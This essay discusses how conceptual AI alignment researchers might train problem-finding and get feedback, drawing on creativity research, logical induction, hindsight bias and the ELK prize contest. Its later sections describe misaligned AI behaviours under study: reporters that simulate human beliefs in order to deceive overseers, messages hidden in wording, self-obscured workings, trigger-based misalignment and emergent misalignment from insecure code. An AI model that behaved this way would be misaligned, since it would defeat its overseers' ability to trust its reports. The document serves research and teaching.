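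One of the six scores, how late a drawing took on its final structure, had almost no correlation with the drawing's originality (0.08). The study is often remembered as showing the opposite. Csikszentmihalyi later recalled that the experts preferred drawings that bore no resemblance to their first strokes. *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*, by the psychologist Keith Sawyer, his former doctoral student, describes problem finders who experimented for as long as fifty minutes before rushing to finish. The 1971 figures support exploring the objects and altering them on paper, but they don't support keeping the question open for as long as possible, which is the advice a trainee might easily take from the story.

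The ratings also show that a student who hears from only one teacher whether a drawing is original gets very noisy feedback. Agreement between individual judges on originality was only 0.31, partly because the researchers deliberately left the instructions open. One judge equated originality with "honesty" and "naivete". Averaging all five judges' ratings raised the reliability to 0.69. Under the standard formula, the average of n judges' ratings has a reliability of 0.31n ÷ (1 + 0.31(n − 1)), so it would take about twenty judges to reach 0.9. Judges of research ideas may agree no better.

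### Why the artists' careers don't settle it

Five years after the students graduated, the researchers traced 27 of them and reported the results in *The Creative Vision* (1976). They looked at gallery shows, dealers, sales and museum purchases, and at who had left art. Sawyer reports that the problem finders had been far more successful. Of the eleven students who had done the least problem finding, eight had dropped out of art. HKU, a Dutch arts university, says on its page *Problem finding in art* that about half of the whole group had dropped out. If that is right, only about a third of the other students had left.

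The result is impressive for one drawing session, but the study involved no teaching. The 1971 paper warns against inferring that touching many objects causes originality. It treats the handling as an outward sign of how artists normally weigh feelings and impressions in their heads before deciding what to paint. Csikszentmihalyi recalls that one student chose the grapes because they reminded him of summers at an uncle's vineyard in Michigan. If his drawing was original because the grapes meant something to him, telling another student to handle more objects won't help that student draw better. Even a real cause of originality may be impossible to teach, just as a coach can't make basketball players taller.

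Success is also a doubtful measure because it depends on what other people want. The wider study of the school included women. They scored higher than the men on the creativity tests, and their teachers thought they were more promising. Eighteen years after graduation, none of the women was known professionally as an artist, while at least half a dozen of the men were becoming established. Some of the most gifted students had gone into real estate or teaching, and one was a successful plumbing contractor. Csikszentmihalyi concluded that he could not understand creativity by studying individuals alone, because a small group of experts decides which work counts as creative. A problem finder in alignment research would depend on a similar group to recognize their work.

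Researchers have found the same association outside drawing. According to HKU, a 1985 study by Moore replicated it with middle-school writers, though it compared only sixteen pupils. Rostan (1994) studied 80 men working in art or science, some critically acclaimed and others competent, and reviewers of the field count the results as further evidence that problem finding is associated with creative achievement. Scientists are closer to alignment researchers, but these studies also compare people who already differ. Sawyer has since interviewed art and design teachers, and says the best of them teach students to work this way. So experienced teachers think it can be taught, but the interviews don't measure whether their students improve.

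### Courses in creativity

A better test is to teach some people and compare them with others. *The Effectiveness of Creativity Training* (Scott, Leritz and Mumford, 2004) pooled 70 studies of creativity courses, with 4,210 participants. All but three of the studies had a control group. One course lasted less than an hour, while another ran over several semesters.

Many courses taught tricks for having more ideas. In one experiment, people learned a checklist of changes, such as altering the colour or rearranging the parts, then thought of more ways to improve a door knob than untrained people did. That is useful, but the door knob is a presented problem. Other courses included problem finding. The best-known programme, Creative Problem Solving, takes students through six stages, and the first two, "mess finding" and "problem finding", come before anyone proposes a solution. Students hear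 a lecture on each technique, then practise it in exercises.

Michael Mumford, Roni Reiter-Palmon and their colleagues have studied problem construction more directly. In their kind of experiment, a person restates an ambiguous problem in several ways before solving it. For example, a student whose grades are falling because of an evening job could ask how to study more efficiently, how to live on less money, or whether this is the right course to take. Each question leads to a different plan. Such an experiment can show whether restating a problem improves the solution to that problem. To show that the skill can be trained, the same person would have to restate the next problem without a prompt, preferably some weeks later.

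Scott and colleagues measured the benefit of each course by subtracting the control group's average score from the trained group's and dividing by the control group's standard deviation. The average benefit was 0.68. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical trained person did better than about 75 per cent of untrained people. The benefit was larger for tests of problem solving (0.84) and of divergent thinking (0.75), the ability to come up with many different answers. It was only 0.35 when people had to make something that judges rated for creativity. An alignment researcher's framing of a problem is more like something made for judges than an answer on a test, so 0.35 is the more relevant number.

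To find out which parts of the training mattered, three judges rated how strongly each course exercised eight mental processes, from identifying the problem to monitoring the solution. Emphasis on problem identification was more closely related to the size of a course's effect than emphasis on any of the other seven. The correlation across studies was 0.37, and problem identification had a weight of 0.48 when the analysis controlled for the other processes. This is the review's closest support for the claim that problem finding can be taught, and readers may well take it as evidence that it can.

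Nobody assigned courses at random to emphasise problem identification, so the courses that did may have been better in other ways. Courses also did better when they were built on a general model of creativity (0.39) or used realistic exercises (0.31), and a well-planned course could have all of these features. More importantly, the outcome was a score on a creativity test, which may not have involved finding a problem. The result suggests that practice in identifying problems makes people more creative, but it doesn't show whether they then find better problems. The correlation was a little higher, at 0.43, when the outcome was a rating of what people produced, but with only 16 estimates it would have to reach about 0.50 to be statistically significant.

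The review is less encouraging about judging ideas, the ability that conceptual researchers find hardest to get feedback on. Greater emphasis on idea evaluation was associated with larger effects on problem-solving tests (0.51) but smaller effects on rated products (−0.39). The second figure could be due to chance, since it comes from the same 16 estimates.

Instructor feedback shows a similar split. It correlated with larger effects on problem solving and on products (0.25 for both), and with smaller effects on divergent thinking (−0.28). Scott and colleagues suggest that feedback helps people shape a product but may inhibit them when the task is open, because it imposes somebody else's standards. This resembles aysja's worry that a demand for feedback pushes researchers towards questions others have already formalised. But given the number of studies, none of the three correlations is large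 enough to rule out chance. They are a reason to run an experiment in which some trainees get feedback while generating framings and others get it only afterwards.

### How much of the effect is real

The 2004 figures were probably too high, and there were signs of this at the time. Studies with small samples had an average effect of 1.00, compared with 0.35 for larger ones. Chance affects the results of small studies more, so if journals prefer positive findings, the small studies they publish will tend to overestimate the effect.

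In *The Impact of Creativity Training on Creative Performance*, Sio and Lortie-Forgues (2024) combined 169 studies from five decades, 48 of them unpublished, and found an average effect of 0.53 standard deviations. Several corrections for publication bias lowered the estimate to between 0.29 and 0.32. At 0.3, the typical trained person does better than about 62 per cent of untrained people. Even this estimate may be too high, because design flaws were common and had probably inflated the results. These flaws showed little sign of becoming rarer over the decades. Some of the courses were commercial products evaluated by the people who sold them.

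Sio and Lortie-Forgues also criticise the 2004 review for giving small and large studies equal weight, and for testing its reliability with a method that understates publication bias. They extend their doubts to its conclusions about which kinds of course work best, so the finding on problem identification needs retesting too. If bias inflated the result for creative products by the same proportion as the average, the true figure would be about 0.2 rather than 0.35. That is a rough guess, but 0.2 would still compare well with other teaching. Sio and Lortie-Forgues cite a review of 747 trials of educational programmes in which the average was 0.16.

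So creativity courses probably have some effect, but it is less clear that they would help researchers. In the 2004 review, about three-fifths of the studies that recorded ages were of children under 14, and only three of all 70 studies took place at work. Gifted participants gained less than others (0.38 against 0.72), perhaps because they already had the skills. The estimate for gifted participants came from eight studies and was too imprecise to rule out no gain. People who apply to do alignment research are more like the gifted group. Valgeirsdóttir and Onarheim, in *Studying creativity training programs*, looked for quantitative studies of adults published since 2004. They found 22 publications, whose methods differed so much that it was hard to compare how well the courses had worked.

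Critics of creativity training also complain that researchers often test people immediately after a course, on material very similar to the exercises. The 2004 review partly addresses these complaints. Effects were about as large in studies that waited longer before testing, and people who took one long course still showed gains in divergent thinking up to two years later. Effects were not markedly larger on tests that resembled the exercises.

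Transfer between kinds of work is more doubtful. John Baer designed exercises for writing poetry, in which pupils invented words and descriptions that suggested other things. The pupils then wrote more creative poems than a control group, but their stories were no more creative. Poems are surely closer to stories than either is to a definition of agency or a plan for controlling a machine, so practice in framing problems would have to use problems from alignment, or ones very like them.

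Scott and colleagues doubt that the courses build expertise, since most are too short. They think people learn a few strategies for using knowledge they already have, which would explain why an hour can make a difference. A person can learn in an afternoon to restate a question three ways before answering it. This skill is modest, but it takes so little time to teach that even a small benefit would justify teaching it. Learning to judge which of the three versions is worth a year of work probably takes much more than an afternoon.

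### Feedback on a question nobody has asked

The research on creativity training does not contradict aysja's point that Darwin could get no feedback on a question he had not thought to ask. But a teacher's feedback on how a student framed a past problem can help the student form a habit that they will still have when they meet an unknown one. If aysja means that feedback can never improve a person's chances of finding a new question, the training studies are evidence against this, but only weak evidence, because they measured originality on small tasks.

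The art students give a different reason to doubt the claim. Csikszentmihalyi says some of them based their next strokes on the first ones, and by the end they were solving a problem that had emerged from the drawing. They had no goal, but like Faraday with his experiments, they could respond to the result of each mark. Writing out an argument in full may give a conceptual researcher similar feedback, such as when a definition turns out to cover a case it wasn't meant to cover.

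But an artist's problem only has to lead to an interesting picture, which critics can judge the same day, whereas a framing in alignment can be original and still send people in the wrong direction for years. The outcomes in the 2004 review range from test scores to attitudes, but none measures whether anyone's question turned out to be worth asking. The study of the art students did follow up years later, but it measured their careers.

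## Reconstructing questions that have since been settled

Nobody can yet say which of today's alignment questions will prove worth asking, but we often know which older ones were. A trainer can take one of these older questions, show a trainee only what researchers knew before they settled it, and ask for a framing or a next step. The trainee writes down an answer and then reads what the researchers did. The feedback comes within the hour and is richer than the answer key to a physics puzzle, because finished research includes the reasons for its conclusions.

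### Film study

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, compares PhD students to basketball players who have reached the NBA and hope to keep improving just by playing games. Real players also watch films of rivals, past greats and themselves. Researchers have no such films, because most of their work happens in their heads and published papers leave out any thought that would be hard to defend.

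Steinhardt's nearest substitute is a blog like Andrew Gelman's. People send Gelman, a statistician, new papers, and he immediately writes down what convinces him and what looks sketchy. Steinhardt thinks he learned more statistics from reading these posts than from his classes. He prefers a blogger's early posts because writers become more guarded as their audience grows. For decisions that take years to play out, he reads detailed histories such as *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, which covers physicists' dead ends as well as their discoveries.

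One reader objected that blogs show how experts judge research but not how they produce it. Many people understand a field well without ever adding to it. Steinhardt replied that judging earlier work is among the more important research skills. His reply carries some weight for conceptual alignment research, where judging framings is the ability that gets the least feedback. But Gelman judges finished papers, while a conceptual researcher has to judge a framing before anyone has done the work, with much less to go on.

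Records of people at work come closer to what the objector wanted. Another reader recommended videos in which the mathematician Timothy Gowers records himself solving problems. Alignment has a few such records too, including a research journal that Thomas Kwa kept, listed on LessWrong's *Research Taste* page, and a case-study interview with Caspar Oesterheld on how to do conceptual research, listed on GreaterWrong's *Research Taste* page. The objector also argued that basketball players are all trying to win the same game, whereas two alignment researchers rarely want to do the same research.

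Steinhardt says students who adopt habits like these often improve quickly, but he offers no measurements. Watching alone is not practice, because the viewer makes no attempt that could turn out wrong. A chess student can turn watching into practice by covering the next move of a recorded game, choosing a move, and then comparing it with the one played.

Histories of science can be used the same way. *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), a note by the AI researcher Chris Olah, advises people to read them and think about why some researchers pursued important directions that their contemporaries ignored. Olah reasons that testing a research idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback on taste each year. Exercises like this supply far more feedback, though of lower quality. A reader can stop where the researchers' paths diverge, pick one, and then read on to check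 the guess.

### A worked example: probabilities for unproved statements

Suppose it is the end of 2015 and the trainee's question is how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted. Mathematicians are fairly confident of some conjectures and grow more confident when somebody proves a related result, but it is unclear what rule, if any, they should follow.

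Ordinary probability theory has no way to represent uncertainty about a mathematical claim that hasn't been worked out yet. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. In standard logic, every statement implies a true mathematical claim, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies this one. Anyone who obeys the rule must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without having calculated it. Only someone who already knew every logical consequence of their beliefs could do that. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) reports that people have recognised this problem since at least 1950.

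The trainee also learns what others had tried. Ian Hacking suggested in 1967 that a reasoner may break the rule until someone proves the implication, which leaves open what to believe in the meantime. Abram Demski published an algorithm in 2012 whose probabilities become consistent if it runs forever. Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined an attractive set of probabilities in 2013, but no computer can even approximate it. According to an old argument, a person's beliefs are irrational if a bookmaker could use them to sell that person a set of bets sure to lose, known as a Dutch book. Ellery Eells objected in 1990 that this standard demands too much, since a bookmaker could do it just by knowing one logical fact that the person doesn't.

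A sensible first step is to list what a good method would have to do. Garrabrant and colleagues did this because "it's not clear what would count as a satisfactory solution". They collected seventeen requirements from the literature, and their method meets twelve. A trainee might propose some of the following.

| What the trainee asks for | What happened in 2016 |
|---|---|
| A computer can carry out the method | Met |
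| Given unlimited time, the beliefs become fully consistent | Met |
| Two claims that exclude each other get probabilities adding up to no more than 1, even before anyone can prove either | Met approximately, after some time |
| "This very late digit of π is a 7" gets about 10 per cent | Met, if such digits really are hard to predict |
| Confidence in a general claim approaches certainty as the confirming examples approach all the examples there are | Impossible together with the first two |
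| The method is fast enough to use | Not met |
| It gives sensible answers about what would follow if a known theorem were false | Unclear |

Trainees probably learn the most from the fifth row. Its requirement looks as reasonable as the others, and the logician Haim Gaifman proposed it in 1964, but no method can satisfy it along with the first two. A trainee who wrote it down gets prompt, accurate feedback that they failed to check its consequences.

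The trainee then compares ways to frame the problem. One is to look for an algorithm that meets the requirements one by one. Garrabrant and colleagues instead returned to the bookmaker argument and asked for beliefs that no bookmaker *with limited computing power* could exploit. This answers Eells's objection, since such a bookmaker doesn't know every logical fact either.

"Logical Induction" describes a market with a share for every mathematical statement. A share is worth a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents represents a probability of 50 per cent. Every day a slow process of deduction publishes more theorems, the reasoner posts new prices, and traders buy and sell at those prices. The value of a trader's holdings depends on which statements are true, so we value them under every possibility that the published theorems have not yet ruled out.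 A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. The logical induction criterion is that no trader can exploit the market using a strategy that a computer can work out in polynomial time, which roughly means reasonably quickly.

Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on the tenth day, the trader has risked at most $4.50 by then. From that day on, every share is certain to be worth a dollar, so the trader gains another 50 cents a day forever, and the reasoner fails the criterion.

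A trader can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. For example, two statements may both be unprovable even though there is a proof that at least one of them is true. Suppose a share of the first costs 20 cents and a share of the second costs 30. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total, and once the proof appears they are worth at least $10, whichever statement is true. To be safe from this trader, the reasoner has to make the two prices add up to at least a dollar. So to stop losing money, the reasoner must learn the rules of probability, which looked impossible to follow at the start.

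The digits of π are a similar case. If the reasoner keeps pricing a share in "this digit is a 7" at 30 cents, a trader can sell one for each new digit. On average the trader receives 30 cents and pays out 10 per share, and can limit the risk of a bad run by keeping the bets small.

Garrabrant and colleagues built their algorithm to be computable and to resist such traders, and then proved that ten of the other requirements follow. One easily missed difficulty is a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Traders should buy it below 50 cents, where it is true, and sell it at 50 cents or more, where it is false. A trader who switches abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents can therefore exploit any price. For this reason, the criterion covers only traders whose orders change smoothly with the price, since a trader who moves smoothly from buying to selling must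 do neither at some price in between.

A trainee could have found most of the necessary ideas in the earlier literature. Hacking and Eells had both called for a weaker version of the bookmaker argument, and Scott Aaronson had argued in 2013 that limits on computation must be part of any answer.

By his own account, Garrabrant reached the idea by a different route. In 2013 he and Demski began with a proposal that they later dropped because it could sharply lower the probability of B after learning that A implies B. In 2014 he set himself a much narrower problem, which he called the Benford test. To pass, a method must learn to assign a probability of about 30 per cent (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.301) to the claim that a number far too large to calculate starts with a 1. By March 2015 he had an ugly algorithm that passed. He then noticed that its probability for a single statement might never settle. Demski's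 older method didn't have this problem, but it wasn't built for the test. Garrabrant spent most of the next year trying to get both properties in one method. In February 2016, while walking to work, he saw that both would follow if no gambler could beat the market. He and his colleague Jessica Taylor had the core of the proof that day.

If a trainee suggests starting with the first digits of huge numbers, the suggestion looks like a digression when compared with the finished paper, although it was one of Garrabrant's most productive steps. His history and the posts he wrote along the way are a better answer key than the paper for practising next steps. One of those posts, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, describes an approach that failed the Benford test, and the only reason it gives for including the attempt is that its failure is "surprising and insightful".

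### Hiding most of a paper

In July 2026 Dani Roytburg and Shi Feng gave language models a similar exercise. They did this to measure how well the models plan research, not to train anyone, but their results show how well finished papers work as an answer key.

They had Claude Opus 4.8 divide four recent AI alignment papers into separate claims and hide all but the main claim of each. In the paper on model spec midtraining, for instance, Anthropic researchers trained models on documents setting out different values, then on identical examples of preferences about cheese. Each model later applied the values from its own documents to new subjects such as art and transport. The models being tested were shown this result and had to predict the follow-up experiments.

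Each of seven models attempted each paper four times at every budget, from 4 to 64 proposals. Each proposal had to state what the experimenters would change, what they would measure, and what a result would establish. Opus 4.8 also served as judge. It counted a proposal as a match only if it made the same change as a hidden experiment, whatever result it predicted. The table gives the average for the best single model and the total when all the models' proposals are pooled.

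| Subject of the paper | Hidden claims | Best model, 4 proposals | Best model, 64 proposals | Pooled, 64 proposals each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model spec midtraining | 8 | 2.2 | 6.5 | 8 |
| Prefill awareness | 12 | 3.2 | 8.8 | 10 |
| Alignment pretraining | 9 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7 |
| Conditional misalignment | 7 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

(For alignment pretraining the figures leave out two models that Roytburg and Feng suspected of having memorised the paper.)

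The pooled figures overstate how well the method works, because they combine up to 1,792 proposals for a single paper, from seven models making 64 proposals on each of four attempts. A human trainee is more likely to write four proposals, and with four, even the best model recovered an average of about a quarter of the hidden claims on the three easier papers.

Scores varied about 1.4 times as much between papers as between models. In the paper on conditional misalignment, researchers had trained models on cooking recipes, some of which recommended poisonous fish. Those models answered standard test questions normally but gave harmful answers when a question mentioned fish or the sea. Five of the paper's seven hidden claims concerned inoculation prompting, a technique in which developers train a model on bad behaviour with a prompt that calls for it, hoping that the model will behave well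 without the prompt. None of the models being scored connected the recipe experiment to inoculation prompting. Even after Roytburg and Feng revealed one of the five claims, the models found the nearest of the others in only about a quarter of their attempts.

The models' alternative proposals were often good. One suggested reversing the training data, so that the fish recipes were safe and the others poisonous, to check whether the effect depended on fish. Another proposed giving the trained model to testers who hadn't seen the data, to find out whether they could discover what triggered the effect. Roytburg and Feng thought such proposals seemed valid, but the judge scored them as failures. The researchers had assumed only that a paper follows one of many correct paths, but a judge that compares proposals with one paper can't reward the other paths.

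A researcher building a similar benchmark objected that four papers and a handful of attempts make a small sample, and that different instructions might have got more out of the models. The researcher also pointed out that the memorisation check was clearly wrong about Claude Haiku 4.5, which came out two months before the paper it had supposedly memorised. Roytburg agreed that the check, which relied on the models' own reports, "was not great", and tried another, asking the models to name each paper's authors from its title. None could name any author of the paper in question. The critic replied that it would be better to ask what a model remembers of a paper's contents. Neither thought that memorisation had driven the results.

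The critic also doubted that most papers consist of a main finding and the experiments that support it. In some papers, the researchers could justifiably have gone in many directions, which makes a prediction hard to grade. Roytburg partly agreed and suggested hiding claims at random instead. The number of hidden claims also depends on which model divides the papers into claims. GPT-5.5 found 1.2 to 1.5 times as many claims as Opus.

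The critic's solution was to concentrate on experiments that researchers more or less have to run to test a claim. In an earlier study of AI misbehaviour, for example, researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions about 20 per cent of the time. They then trained another copy on nearly the same requests with secure code, and that copy didn't show the effect. Without that comparison, nobody could tell whether the code's insecurity caused the harmful answers. A trainee who leaves it out has made a mistake, whereas one who doesn't think of inoculation prompting has just had different ideas from the researchers who did.

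Trainees can therefore use finished work to find necessary steps they missed, but when they propose something that isn't in the paper, somebody has to judge whether it is any good. Critical reading can be practised without that judgment. *Fake Journal Club*, an essay on Gwern.net, suggests training people on research papers that are partly fake. Whoever planted the fake part knows where it is and can check the trainees' answers against it.

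### Knowing how it turned out

A trainee who reads the answer may also decide too easily that it was obvious. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this tendency, now called hindsight bias, in experiments on Israeli students (*Hindsight ≠ foresight*, 1975, reprinted 2003). The students read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Fischhoff first told some students which outcome had "really" happened, but he gave most of them a false one.

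Students who knew nothing of the outcome put the probability of a British victory at 34 per cent on average, while those told that the British had won put it at 57 per cent. Across all the events, being told an outcome raised its estimated probability by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as if they had not been told, and the estimate still rose by 9.2 points. Students who believed that the British had won also gave more weight to the fact that British officers had learned caution after early defeats.

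Attempts to repeat the study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and two later failures. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* records a successful replication, with 608 participants, of a related 1977 experiment. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*, Fischhoff's own retrospective, reports that later studies found the bias in many different settings. The bias is probably real, but 10.8 points is not a reliable estimate of its size in a training exercise.

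Writing an answer down beforehand removes part of the problem. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various events were. Months later, when recalling their estimates, the same people overstated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. They could have corrected this by checking a dated note. But a trainee can still read a vague note generously. "Something to do with betting" may look in retrospect like the logical induction criterion, although the hard part was deciding which bettors to allow.

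Fischhoff compares looking back from an outcome to solving a maze from the exit, which hides the places where one might have got lost. Trainers have this problem too when they prepare the exercise. To learn what people knew about unproved statements before 2016, they would naturally turn to the survey in *Logical Induction*, which was written after the solution had been found. The survey mentions a 2012 paper about a learning algorithm that bets on events because the market in *Logical Induction* extends that paper's idea. Seeing the 2012 paper on a short reading list would give a trainee a large hint. It would be fairer to use documents written before the solution, including those whose approaches failed.

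According to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, but helping them reconstruct their past perspective might reduce it. A well-prepared exercise gives people that help, so it could reduce the bias as well as be affected by it.

### Dead ends and open disputes

History preserves successes much better than failures. L Rudolf L argues in *A model of research skill* that the fastest way to acquire taste is to see many research ideas succeed or fail, but warns that published papers are a biased source of examples. Olah quotes the AI researcher Christian Szegedy, who felt that most of his errors came from listening to respected mentors and that most of his best work was on ideas everybody had at first called useless or uninteresting. Olah finds a lot of truth in this but warns of survivorship bias. If a hundred researchers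 defy their mentors and five turn out to be right, the histories will be about those five, and a trainee who learns from these histories will be far too willing to persist.

A trainer can correct for this by including questions where the right answer is to give up. A good example would be to show the trainee how Garrabrant and Demski's first proposal assigned probabilities, then ask what flaw led the pair to drop it.

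The larger problem is that there are few suitable questions. A person can do each exercise only once, and only if they don't already know the answer. Many people who want to work on alignment theory will already know the answer in the case of logical induction. Few other conceptual questions in alignment have an answer that everyone accepts. Roytburg and Feng point out that researchers don't even agree on how to define "scheming", the word for an AI system secretly working against its developers. If a trainer treats one side of an unresolved dispute as the correct answer, the trainee learns to agree with the trainer.

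Even logical induction is settled only in part. Garrabrant and colleagues call it a partial solution and describe their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They prove that beliefs meeting the criterion have the properties they list, but not that alignment researchers needed a theory of such beliefs. A trainee in problem framing most needs to practise judging whether such a theory is needed.

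Trainers could take more of their questions from mathematics and the older sciences, which have plenty of settled ones, but the training then depends on the skill transferring to alignment. Olah suggests an exercise that avoids the shortage of settled questions and most of the hindsight. Researchers who brainstorm regularly have tens or hundreds of ideas for every one they try, and others eventually publish some of the rest. Researchers who wrote down what they expected beforehand can compare it with the published result. These are real questions from their own field, and nobody knew the answers when they made their predictions, but they have to wait for somebody else to do the work.

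## Counterexamples as feedback: the contest on eliciting latent knowledge

A person can show that a proposed answer to an open question fails without knowing the right answer. A trainee working on an unsolved alignment problem can therefore get feedback from anyone who finds a case where their proposal fails. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), then about a year old, tried this on a large scale. In December 2021 it published a problem it couldn't solve, along with its own failed attempts, and the following month it began offering outsiders money for better ones.

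### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a vault that contains a diamond. An AI system operates a complicated set of defences against thieves. It uses a predictor, which takes what a camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system searches for actions that lead to such videos.

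Some of those actions keep the diamond safe. Others might swap it for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. The owner can't tell the difference by watching. The predictor apparently contains the missing information, because it could hardly predict what a hijacked camera will show without somehow representing the hijacking. Training the predictor to report this information is the problem that Christiano and colleagues call eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

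Their basic plan is to attach a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. The reporter learns from examples that people have labelled correctly. But people can't correctly label cases where they would be fooled, so the training has to produce a reporter that answers honestly in those cases without having seen any.

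### Playing builder and breaker

Christiano and colleagues work on this by playing a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a possible situation in which the training would produce a reporter that gives wrong answers. The builder may argue that the situation is inconsistent or that the training would still work in it, but can't dismiss it as unlikely. If the objection stands, the builder needs a new strategy.

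The builder's first idea is to train the reporter on easy cases. A weak AI runs the vault, so people can follow everything it does and label the videos correctly. A reporter that gets all of these right might also get harder ones right.

The breaker points out that two different reporters would get every easy case right. The "direct translator" uses the predictor's state to report whether the diamond is there. The "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. They disagree only when the video would fool a person, and the training data contains no such videos, so training doesn't favour the direct translator. If people mislabel a few videos, training will favour the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

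The builder now looks for training examples that the simulator would get wrong. One person could operate the vault, try to fool the others, and then label the video. Suppose people could think of a hundred flaws in the camera's software if they looked. The operator exploits flaw 9. An observer happens to think of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that all is well. A reporter that simulates this observer gives the wrong answer, so training penalizes it.

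The breaker replies with a better simulator, which imitates an observer who checks all hundred flaws. This simulator also passes the new training, since the operator can use only tricks that a person could think of. Later the vault's AI corrupts the camera's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that no person knows, and the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

So the builder brings in AI assistants to teach people about transistors and everything else, until human operators can use such tricks in the training. The breaker answers that training a network to predict things may be a more efficient way to acquire knowledge than anything resembling science. For instance, a network that predicts how proteins fold may need far less compute than one that can also explain the folding to us. With comparable compute, the predictor could then contain knowledge that even the best-taught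 people lack, and a reporter that simulates those people would miss it.

After one more failure of this kind, Christiano and colleagues turn from the examples to the reporter's inner workings. The simulator's answer depends on what the video will show, which the predictor computes last, so the builder proposes penalising reporters that rely on that late result. The breaker imagines a thief who first rigs the camera to show the diamond whatever happens, and who will steal it only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the thief will take it. A reporter penalised for using late results can therefore give the simulator's answer before the honest one is available.

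### Feedback by argument

Nobody had to train a network for any of this. A reader can check the objection about the hundred flaws in a few minutes by asking whether the improved simulator would pass the training and then fail afterwards. Christiano and colleagues say they can test many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement and test one. In an earlier post, *My research methodology*, Christiano explains that it is often easier to think of one story about how an algorithm fails than to work out how it behaves in practice.

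The rules also limit which counterexamples the breaker may use. A counterexample counts only if the model can interpret the question, has the information to answer it correctly, and still gives a plainly wrong answer. Cases where people might argue about whether the diamond was really "in the room" don't count. This prevents most of the disputes about who has won that make philosophical argument so slow.

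This is unusually good feedback for conceptual work. The task is defined, and each failure leads directly to another attempt. A counterexample also shows what to change, unlike the answer key to a physics puzzle. For example, someone who proposed using a human operator learns that the training must somehow include tricks beyond human knowledge. A breaker's valid objection also counts even if nobody had thought of it before, whereas a judge who compares research ideas with a finished paper has to mark good but unexpected ones as misses.

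The game is less useful for coming up with ideas. *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* notes that published descriptions of the method contain little about what a researcher does besides proposing solutions and counterexamples.

### The contest

The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* set a standard that strategies in the game had to meet to win a prize. ARC listed the counterexamples it had found and promised $5,000 for any strategy that it needed a new counterexample to defeat. It offered up to $50,000 for a strategy it hadn't considered if the strategy was especially promising or took a new idea to defeat. Entrants could also email a rough outline. If ARC had time, it would reply with a verdict ranging from "This qualifies" to "This definitely doesn't qualify", and in some cases name the issue to fix.

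The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals in January and February 2022, according to its *ELK prize results*. ARC awarded $274,000 in total, through 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, but no proposal won $50,000.

About 16 per cent of the proposals won a prize, meaning that ARC thought they got past every counterexample on its list. ARC did not say how many of the other 165 failed because of a known counterexample and how many failed for another reason, such as vagueness. The true pass rate may be a little higher than 16 per cent, because ARC did not give separate prizes to a person who sent several good proposals.

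ARC eventually found an objection to every main family of proposals, including the winners. Here are four of them.

| Proposal | Counterexample | Best award |
|---|---|---|
| Reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's state changes, even if the video stays the same | The reporter uses the state like a roll of dice, to pick one of the stories that fit the video | Honourable mention |
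| Penalise a reporter if another model can learn from it how to predict people's beliefs | The reporter scrambles its own workings so that nothing can be learned from them | Honourable mention |
| Penalise answers that jump when the world changes only slightly | The predictor stores facts as sentences, so that adding "not" is a tiny change in its state and a huge one in the world | Prize |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors, starting with one simple enough for honesty to be easiest | The predictor adopts a second way of predicting, and simulating a person is the cheapest way to report on it | Prize |

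About half of the winners proposed making the reporter's answers useful to another AI. In *ELK contest submission*, Krakovna, Varma and Kumar require the model to rely on the reporter's output to make its own predictions. A human simulator omits what the model knows about a hidden theft, so the predictions should be worse.

One reply is that the reporter could hide the information in its choice of words. "The diamond is safe" could mean one thing to the other AI and "Yes, it's safe" another. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) thought such tricks were nearly always possible, so it gave only honourable mentions to the proposals that failed to prevent them. Other entrants blocked the tricks, for example by restricting the reporter to a few possible answers or by checking its answers for consistency. To defeat these entries, ARC had to suppose that the reporter could hide its messages in plausible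 claims about things nobody can observe, such as events on the dark side of the moon. ARC regarded this as a further pessimistic assumption about the world and awarded these entries prizes.

It was not always clear whether a counterexample was new. ARC admitted to "many fuzzy judgment calls" and to applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. The objection to one group of proposals had exactly the same structure as a published one but was not technically the same, and ARC found it ambiguous whether those proposals deserved a prize. An entrant can check a counterexample but has to take the grade on trust, and experts who grade ideas may disagree.

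### Whether the entrants improved

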